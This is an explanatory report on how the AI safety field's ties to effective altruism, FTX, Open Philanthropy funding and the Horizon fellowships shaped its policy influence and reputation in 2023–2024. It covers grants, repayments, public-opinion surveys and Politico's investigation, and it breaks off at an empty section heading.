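# How ties to effective altruism, FTX and the OpenAI board crisis affected AI safety's policy influence in 2023–2024

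## What had the AI safety field built before 2023?

The AI safety field comprises the researchers, organisations and funders working to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It grew up largely inside effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. Few people in government paid the field much attention until the policy surge, the rush of government activity on AI from spring 2023 to the end of 2024. When the surge began, the field already had its own think tanks, fellowships and personal networks, many of them funded by one foundation. It also had ties to the companies building the most powerful AI systems and to Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's best-known donor, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed. Opponents of AI regulation used these ties against the field, and so did researchers who wanted a different kind of regulation.

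### The ideas, and who paid for them

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, the name dates from 2012, when people from that group and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours set up the Centre for Effective Altruism. The pledge is based on the claim that some charities do far more good than others, and *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, puts the difference at 100 or even 1,000 times for the same resources.

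At first that reasoning mostly favoured cheap health programmes in poor countries. Longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, led part of the movement to other causes. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, then an event that prevents that future is worse than almost any other, and even a tiny cut in its probability is worth a lot of money. Longtermists therefore became interested in existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Advanced AI became their top concern because systems more capable than people might pursue goals that nobody intended, and because hardly anyone was working on the problem.

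This conclusion does not strictly require longtermism. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now living, even without counting future people. But many of the field's early staff and donors did reach this conclusion through longtermism.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical path into the field: a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the web forums, takes a job at an AI company and then notices that the same community is shaping what journalists and officials think about AI. Career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions brought people and ideas into the community. It was close-knit and relied heavily on trust and reputation, which carries a risk of monoculture, as *Epistemic Norms for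 AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes in its summary of the study. The field also did much of this work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field avoided academia's drawbacks this way but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

Most of the field's money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund. It was funding the field's older institutions well before AI became a political subject. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years for the institute, one of the earliest. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* shows how far Open Philanthropy outweighed other donors, estimating that it gave $63.6 million in 2024, compared with $13.2 million from the Survival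 and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. For part of 2022, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund seemed likely to become a second large source.

### Think tanks and fellowships

The largest single investment in policy was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years to start the think tank, which would focus first on AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and his team included former CIA, Pentagon and homeland security officials. They were mostly not effective altruism insiders, although Open Philanthropy valued Matheny's interest in cost-effective ways of doing good.

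The foundation reasoned that demands for government action on AI would grow and that officials would then need good advice. It also said it worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI, might prompt heavy regulation that could be premature and harmful.

In 2021, CSET received more money from Open Philanthropy. CSET put the new grant at $42 million, enough to last through 2025, and its total funding at over $100 million. Open Philanthropy lists $8 million that January and $38.92 million in August. The figures do not quite match, but on either count Open Philanthropy was supplying nearly all of CSET's budget. Other donors included the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* entry lists $3 million in March 2022 for CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity.

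In Britain, the Centre for the Governance of AI began within Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which received funding from Open Philanthropy, and became independent in 2021. Helen Toner's career illustrates how small this world was. She worked at Open Philanthropy, studied China's AI sector from Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford centre, then joined CSET's founding team and, in 2021, OpenAI's board.

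The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Center for a New American Security, an established Washington think tank, also received several Open Philanthropy grants, including one in 2020 for its researcher Paul Scharre's work.

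The Horizon Institute for Public Service put people directly into policy jobs. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first cohort of fellows. According to Politico, the foundation "effectively created" Horizon. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that the founders were consultants who ran the fellowship until they had their own legal entity, and that the foundation took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

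Horizon's fellows look for a host, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work at a think tank or government office. The fellow and host choose the subject together, as Horizon explained in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress.

None of this was new in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had been placing scientists in Congress since 1973, and Open Philanthropy had already paid $246,564 for a Georgetown policy fellowship in December 2021. Horizon's link with effective altruism has lasted. The movement's main website advertises the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and a Binghamton University notice for students, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), shows that Horizon is recruiting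 for 2027.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to benefit more from the resulting partnership than from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI came sooner than expected, a laboratory at the frontier would have far more influence over the outcome than any group working only on risk.

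The same write-up ended with a disclosure that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships were therefore already public before 2023. Vipul Naik, a close observer of the foundation, lists two of his 2017 posts in *Open Philanthropy Project*, one from 31 March about the grant and one from August about a change in the foundation's policy on relationship disclosures. After the change, the foundation generally stopped including these disclosures in its grant write-ups.

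The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which extended the ties to a second company. Moskovitz joined its $124 million funding round in 2021. Politico reported that by October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who had handled the CSET grant, held one of Anthropic's four board seats, and Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, had just become a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Moskovitz also had an older business link to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

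Open Philanthropy replied that the 2017 money was a grant that bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. These replies address the charge of profiteering reasonably well, but they address less well the charge that funders, think tanks and companies were too close to check one another.

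### How an outside body can pay for government staff

Much of the later argument concerned the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Congress passed it mainly to strengthen state and local government, partly by lending them federal experts. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) shows that within about five years federal agencies had begun using the Act to bring outsiders in instead. A 1978 amendment opened it to nonprofits whose work concerns public management. By 2022, people on assignments under the Act filled 12.3% of full-time-equivalent posts at the National Science Foundation.

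An assignment starts with a written agreement between the agency, the outside employer and the employee, who must already have worked for that employer for 90 days. The employee keeps the old job while serving in government for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The cost is negotiable, and the agency may cover all, some or none of it, according to the federal personnel office's official guide, OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. A university or nonprofit can therefore pay the whole salary of someone doing government work, though federal conflict-of-interest law applies to that person throughout the assignment.

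The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is a doubtful basis for Horizon's placements on Capitol Hill, although Politico described it as the basis for those as well as for placements in agencies. The regulation in force, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), lists the executive agencies, the courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress, but no House or Senate office.

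Congress has its own rules for fellows paid by outside sponsors. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) tells members not to give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly. The Senate has a similar ban and also requires disclosure of the sponsor and the amount paid, but enforcement is weak. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that about 14% of 442 Senate reports from 2016 to 2018 left out the source of the money. The House required no such reports.

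### Reputational liability and conflict of interest

A reputational liability is a tie that opponents can use to discredit a person, organisation or proposal, whatever the merits of the case. A conflict of interest is narrower, and for federal employees it has a legal test. Cui and colleagues explain that Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars an employee from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which the employee, or an outside organisation employing them, has a financial interest. A "particular matter" is an action focused on specific people or an identifiable class of them, which excludes broad policy.

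A case at the Department of Housing and Urban Development shows that a conflict of interest can exist whatever an organization's reputation. From 2011 to 2014, a woman on an assignment under the Act ran the division that developed rules for public housing bodies while she was also deputy director of a nonprofit that represented those bodies. The department's inspector general called the conflict inherent.

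Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the Biden White House under the Act, and Buchanan helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown paid Buchanan, that Open Philanthropy funded CSET, and that Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. But the government reimbursed Georgetown every month, and the article identifies no personal stake. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. It is hard to find a legal conflict of interest in these facts, but the connections were still useful to Senator Ted Cruz, who named Moskovitz in a 2024 letter complaining that AI companies were steering policy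 from inside.

Karnofsky directed a foundation's AI strategy while married to the president of an AI company, so he had a family interest in how that company fared. Section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest statute, never applied to him because he held no government post. Disclosing the marriage does not remove the interest, and it gives critics a fact to cite.

### From November 2022 to the end of 2024

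| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| April–May 2023 | Open Philanthropy grants RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it |
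| September 2023 | Senators begin closed AI Insight Forums with company heads and researchers |
| October 2023 | Politico publishes its investigation of Horizon and Open Philanthropy; President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the largest models to report to the government |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit; the US announces its AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test advanced models; a jury convicts Bankman-Fried of fraud; OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days |
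| February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, in California |
| April 2024 | The Commerce Department names Paul Christiano head of AI safety at AISI |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election on a platform that promises to repeal Executive Order 14110 |

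## What did the collapse of FTX cost the field?

Sam Bankman-Fried supported the AI safety field mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for research, training and some policy work. FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, also bought a large stake in Anthropic. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the grants stopped, and the company's new managers began asking where the money had gone. The damage to the field's reputation is harder to measure than the financial losses, partly because the largest surveys asked the general public, who had barely heard of effective altruism.

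### The Future Fund's grants

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and made 262 grants and investments, worth roughly $132 million, in about four months. Of these, 76 were for AI and totaled about $20 million, less than the fund spent on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million) or on effective altruism ($34 million). At that pace, the fund would have put about $60 million a year into AI, close to what Open Philanthropy gave the field in 2024.

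The fund gave more than 100 people, called "regrantors", budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and they chose 60 of its 76 AI grants, worth $11 million. When a regrantor recommended a project, the fund's staff checked it mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and a decision usually followed within 72 hours. The system probably reached people whom a conventional foundation would have missed. It also left many small recipients with FTX in their funding history, though many of them probably had little or no contact with Bankman-Fried.

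Some of the money went to policy work in Washington. The public list *FTX grants* includes $1 million in July 2022 for a researcher and an assistant to spend three years on AI policy and high-skilled immigration at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. It also includes $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $490,000 for a summer programme in machine learning safety. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, received $1.25 million. The Center for AI Safety received at least $6.5 million, more than Open Philanthropy gave it later in 2022.

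*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a round-up of evidence from June 2023, concluded that by far the biggest effect on fundraising was the loss of FTX's own donations. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about paying for movement-building, a few others were giving more to fill the gap, and fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. These findings came from conversations with fundraisers, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that other donors did not abandon the field.

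### Repayments and claims

US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate sue to recover money it gave away while insolvent, generally in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. Charities can be sued because a donor gets nothing of equal value in return. The estate normally has two years to sue, which for FTX meant until November 2024.

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. In late 2023 it settled with FTX's estate for $26,786,503. Zachary Robinson, who announced the settlement in *EV updates*, said this was 100% of what the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Habryka, in *Habryka's Quick takes*, quotes the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, as reporting a repayment of only $4,246,503, and asks how both figures can be right. The difference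 is exactly $22,540,000, so the regulator most likely counted only the British charity's share and the American charity paid the rest.

Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The charities did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check the finding. The finding also doesn't settle whether leaders missed warning signs, and Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern. At the same time, he announced that the charities would break up and their projects would become independent, because the collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many projects together.

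ARC had an easier decision because it had spent little of its grant and had other supporters willing to replace the money. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, "if not legally", belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the $1.25 million aside and intended to return it unless circumstances changed, such as customers getting all their money back anyway.

The Center for AI Safety was less forthcoming. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the estate asked the bankruptcy court on 25 October 2023 for a subpoena to obtain records of the payments. According to the filing, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), the centre had refused to account for the money voluntarily, despite a phone call in August and emails in October. The estate was asking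 for information at this stage, and the centre may have had good legal reasons to refuse. But the timing was terrible, because the centre had organised that May's statement on the risk of extinction, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 five days after the filing.

Even people who had received small sums from FTX faced the awkward question of whether to return the money. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is an account by one recipient of $33,000, who had spent most of it on legitimate work and still had about $6,000. The recipient said the legal duty to return the money had expired in 2024, but keeping stolen money still seemed wrong.

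### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest commitment to AI was an investment in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried put in roughly $500 million, and the stake stood at 8% when a bankruptcy judge allowed the estate to sell it in early 2024, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) describes the first and larger sale, worth $884 million, that March. CNBC's *FTX estate selling majority stake in AI startup Anthropic for $884 million* reported that the biggest buyer was a company aligned with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. A little over two months later, the estate sold its remaining 15 million shares for about $452 million, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale*.

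The creditors therefore received more than twice what FTX had paid, though they would have received far more by waiting. Anthropic (2026) announced a valuation of $965 billion in May of that year. An undiluted 8% stake would have been worth $77 billion, and even a stake diluted to 2% by later funding rounds would have been worth about $19 billion.

When FTX collapsed, the AI safety field lost the prospect of a second donor on Open Philanthropy's scale, though in hindsight that prospect rested on fraud. FTX's money should not be counted as a loss to the field, because FTX owed its customers billions of dollars and they had first claim on its assets. The collapse left the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy, just before critics began asking how much of AI policy one foundation was paying for.

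### Protect Our Future and the Flynn campaign

Bankman-Fried's political spending had attracted hostile attention well before FTX failed. He spent mainly through Protect Our Future, a political action committee (PAC) that began in January 2022 with the stated aim of electing champions of pandemic prevention. FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022) reports that the PAC had raised $28 million by the end of June, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from FTX's head of engineering. By late July it had spent $21.3 million, all in Democratic primaries for the House, and only two outside groups had spent more. It took advice on candidates from Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that Bankman-Fried helped fund and his brother Gabe ran.

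The PAC spent about half of that money on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon's new 6th district. It spent $10.5 million supporting him and nearly $940,000 attacking his main rival, state representative Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) gives the same total, $11.4 million, which was a record for one PAC's spending on a candidate in a House primary.

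The other two PACs that backed Flynn also received money from Bankman-Fried. Justice Unites Us, which said it aimed to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Its sole donor was Protect Our Future. Because it only started spending in April, it did not have to disclose that donor until after the primary. Its filing first named an unrelated health care group, which it later called a typo. House Majority PAC, which is close to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, spent about $1 million on Flynn and received $6 million from Bankman-Fried. Rivals suspected that it backed Flynn in exchange for the money, but nobody produced proof. Six rivals issued a joint statement condemning the PAC.

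Flynn lost to Salinas, trailing her 41% to 19% in early returns, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas Despite $13 Million* (2022). A week later, the same newspaper's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put spending on Flynn's behalf at $14 million, or more than $1,200 per vote. The vast majority of it came from PACs that Bankman-Fried backed.

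Flynn's campaign was about pandemics, jobs and health care, but his career had connected him to the AI safety field's early networks. *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022), published by Oregon's public broadcaster in April, seven months before the bankruptcy, described these connections. Flynn had studied AI risk at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then worked at Georgetown. His wife had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism at the same time as Bankman-Fried. His former boss at Oxford, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, now awarded biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy and had urged readers of the movement's web forum to donate the legal maximum to Flynn. Flynn told VanderHart that he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried. His spokesman told Michigan Public (2022) that there was no relationship and that the accusations were opposition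 tactics.

Oregon's voters and reporters had good reason to see Flynn as a donor's candidate, whether or not he and the donor had ever spoken. OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022) reports that the source of the money dominated headlines. Flynn's rivals objected to a stranger's fortune promoting a newcomer over women with far more experience in government, not to pandemic prevention. Their objection did not depend on any fraud.

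It is less clear that the label stuck to the AI safety field as a whole. The coverage was mostly about cryptocurrency, and AI was only a detail of Flynn's biography. After the bankruptcy, conservative outlets covered the spending again, this time as a story about Democrats. The Washington Times (2022) discussed Bankman-Fried alongside George Soros as a funder of the left, and Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC* put his political gifts for 2021 and 2022 at about $38 million. He had also given to some Senate Republicans. The lasting consequence for the field was probably that a reporter had now published an account of how jobs, marriages and grants connected its people, and anyone later writing about AI policy could produce a similar one.

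### Who had heard of effective altruism, and what they thought of it

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, has run most of the relevant surveys. These measure awareness and opinion separately, which matters because a scandal cannot change someone's opinion of a movement they have never heard of.

*How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes the baseline survey, which the organisation ran in April 2022 with 6,130 people, weighted to represent the US public. The organisation surveyed the public again after the collapse. According to the June 2023 round-up, awareness was still low, about 99% of those who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and their opinion of the movement had if anything improved.

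Rethink Priorities has since run two waves of a larger survey called Pulse. Respondents first pick the terms they recognise from a list. Those who pick effective altruism and think they understand it are then asked to explain it in their own words. An answer passes the strict test if it clearly refers to one of the movement's core ideas or to people or scandals associated with it. The loose test accepts vaguer answers. The survey asks for explanations because some people claim to recognise terms they don't know; 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which does not exist. The 2024 figures below come from *Pulse 2024* and from the Rethink Priorities report on that wave.

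| | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US adults surveyed | 4,890 | about 5,600 |
| Said they had heard of effective altruism | 12% | 12% |
| Passed the loose test | 2% | 1–2% |
| Passed the strict test | under 1% | about 1% |
| Positive, among those who passed | 51% (strict), 70% (loose) | 65–70% |
| Negative, among those who passed | 38% (strict), 22% (loose) | 20–28% |

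The apparent recovery among the best-informed respondents is weak evidence of a change, since 1% of either sample is only about 50 people, and Rethink Priorities found no reliable change. In the 2025 wave, 20% of US adults had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% had heard of FTX, both slightly down on the year before. Far more Americans therefore knew of Bankman-Fried than of effective altruism, the movement he had promoted.

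Some evidence suggests that FTX hurt effective altruism's reputation among people who knew of both. In 2025, among people who passed the strict test, those who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. The gap was similar on the loose test. The scandal may well explain the gap, but people who follow financial news could also differ in other ways.

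Rethink Priorities also read a short description of the movement to people who had not heard of it. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. Responses were slightly worse than in 2024, with the largest fall among Republicans, older people and those with less education. FTX is unlikely to have caused the fall, because these respondents had not heard of the movement.

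Students seemed little affected. Of 233 students surveyed between November 2022 and February 2023 who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. But one reader of the round-up objected that someone whose opinion had fallen because of FTX might easily answer both questions without mentioning it. A question about concerns or negative opinions would have been a better test.

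Members of the movement took the collapse much harder. *EA Survey 2022* reports that average satisfaction with the community, on a ten-point scale, fell from 7.26 in 2020 to 6.95 among people who answered the 2022 survey after the collapse. That comparison understates the effect because different people answered each time. Of 951 members who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and only 4% gave a higher one. In Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, from December 2022, more than 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

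A year after the collapse, satisfaction among members of the effective altruism community had not clearly recovered. For *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 members between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 and found average satisfaction of 6.77, compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. Yet members remembered being less satisfied "shortly after the FTX collapse" than they were when surveyed. The researchers think it plausible that members were remembering a somewhat later time, when more details had come out, and that satisfaction had since partly recovered. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% cited FTX as a very important reason, and 4% cited OpenAI, whose board had dismissed Sam Altman weeks earlier. The survey also found that 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects.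 People who had left the community were unlikely to answer, so the survey probably understates the damage.

None of these surveys looked separately at congressional staff, officials and technology journalists, the groups that mattered most for AI policy. The June 2023 round-up mentions claims that people in policy were "unusually spooked by FTX" and calls them plausible, although one of its contributors suspected that members working in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared. The 2025 Pulse data give some reason to take the claims seriously. Awareness of effective altruism was highest among people aged 25 to 45, high earners and graduates of elite universities, and many Washington staff fit at least part of that description. The movement could therefore be notorious in the few offices it wanted to influence even if it was almost unknown nationally.

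### Bankman-Fried's name in stories about AI

The subpoena request of October 2023 shows how FTX entered AI coverage. Bloomberg Law covered the request as a bankruptcy story about $6.5 million in transfers from FTX to a nonprofit. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, put Bankman-Fried in its headline and mentioned the fraud charges. In *Hard Numbers*, a round-up of AI news for GZERO Media, Nover listed the transfers alongside items on chips and a new investment in Anthropic. He introduced Bankman-Fried as a devotee of effective altruism, and the headline put "altruistic" in quotation marks.

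The link was informative in all three cases. FTX had been one of the centre's largest funders in 2022, the money may have belonged to defrauded customers, and the centre had declined to account for it voluntarily. Readers who had seen the centre's extinction statement on front pages that spring had a legitimate interest in knowing this. Mentioning FTX would have been equally fair in a story about the AI policy post it had funded at the Federation of American Scientists.

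However, the payment is not evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction, or about why hundreds of scientists signed the statement. Bankman-Fried could not have influenced the statement as a donor, because FTX had been bankrupt for six months when it came out. The link is even weaker for an organisation like CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. Mentioning Bankman-Fried in that case shows only that two donors shared a philosophy, and it distracts readers from the more useful question of what Open Philanthropy was paying for.

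## Why did fellowships and think-tank grants become a news story?

In late 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon investigated what Open Philanthropy was paying for in Washington. Between 13 October and 30 December he published four articles, which covered Horizon's fellows, fellows whom AI companies helped to pay, the RAND Corporation's part in Executive Order 14110, and the culture clash between effective altruists and the rest of Washington. The grants and job placements he described were real, and many were already listed on public websites. He had much less evidence that they had changed policy, except at RAND, whose researchers had supplied drafts for the order.

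### Horizon's fellows on Capitol Hill

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his work on AI legislation. All three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from September's closed AI Insight Forum showed at least two fellows.

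The fellows' actual work in these jobs is harder to establish. According to an Open Philanthropy web page, it would include "drafting legislation", but the offices described a more modest role. Young's spokesman said the senator's fellow was a biosecurity specialist with limited involvement in AI. An aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervised its fellow, and Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have a reason to play down an outsider's role, but Bordelon did not identify a provision in any bill that a Horizon fellow had written.

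Critics speaking on the record made the larger charge, that the network was steering Congress towards the risk of human extinction and away from biased or intrusive AI systems already in use. They included Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress would probably deal with AI once and then lose interest, so time spent on remote dangers was time taken from present ones. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts could discuss both at once. The charge depends heavily on how Congress divides its attention, and neither man offered evidence about that.

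Bordelon's best documentary find was a Google document about recruitment that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", although Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect a particular worldview. By October 2023 the sentence about catastrophic risks was missing from Horizon's page on the fellowship. A Rutgers University notice for the round starting in 2027 lists only "demonstrated interest in emerging technology".

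The old wording does not prove the denials false, because people can be interested in catastrophic risks without believing they are likely. It does show that the programme's first funder wanted people who cared about the funder's own subject, and recruiting this way tends to produce a like-minded group even if nobody's beliefs are tested. The wording may have disappeared because Horizon had become a separate organisation with broader aims, or because it looked bad, but Bordelon did not establish which.

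The story became cruder as others repeated it. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Her summary did not name Horizon and left out both organisations' replies. The word "covertly" was her own, and it poorly described a programme that listed its fellows on its website.

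### The arguments about conflicts and disclosure

Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the main ethical objection. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which the organisation funding them has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Horizon would break this rule only if Open Philanthropy counts as the fellows' funder and has an interest in AI law, and the fellows work on AI law.

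Open Philanthropy was clearly Horizon's funder at the start. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, stressed that it was separate from Horizon, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon now operated independently. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Part of the answer later appeared in tax filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, of which $11.8 million, or 39%, came from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation.

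Whether Open Philanthropy had an interest in AI law depends on what counts as an interest. Stretton pointed to its ties with OpenAI and Anthropic and said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Levine called the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees "misguided". The financial charge also depends on whether the rules in question would favour large AI companies, which the two sides disputed. A policy interest is much easier to prove, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to act on catastrophic risks from AI. That is enough under Stretton's rule, but a rule that strict would also stop a health charity from paying for a fellow who works on health.

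At least some fellows worked directly on AI policy. Zwetsloot defended the programme as "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and said that fellows disagreed about existential risk and that Horizon did not direct them to particular offices. Later evidence partly supports him. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims and heavy regulation. It also described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked on "supporting export controls". Many effective altruists favour that policy, but so do many national security hawks, so it is difficult to tell whose influence the work reflected.

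David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, focused instead on disclosure. He argued that the public should know who ultimately pays the people advising lawmakers, and that fellows should disclose the original source of their money because an intermediary obscures it. Skaggs asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, using a seemingly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

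This argument is stronger than Stretton's, since it holds even if every fellow is scrupulous and open-minded. Levine and Zwetsloot's answers concerned motive and control, so they did not address it, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant. Skaggs went further and suggested an attempt to mask the ties, but there was little sign of one, given how much Bordelon found on the two organisations' own websites. Still, the funding has not become much easier to trace since. Of the $30.1 million in the tax filings, $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings do not identify the people behind nearly half of it.

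### Other people's fellows

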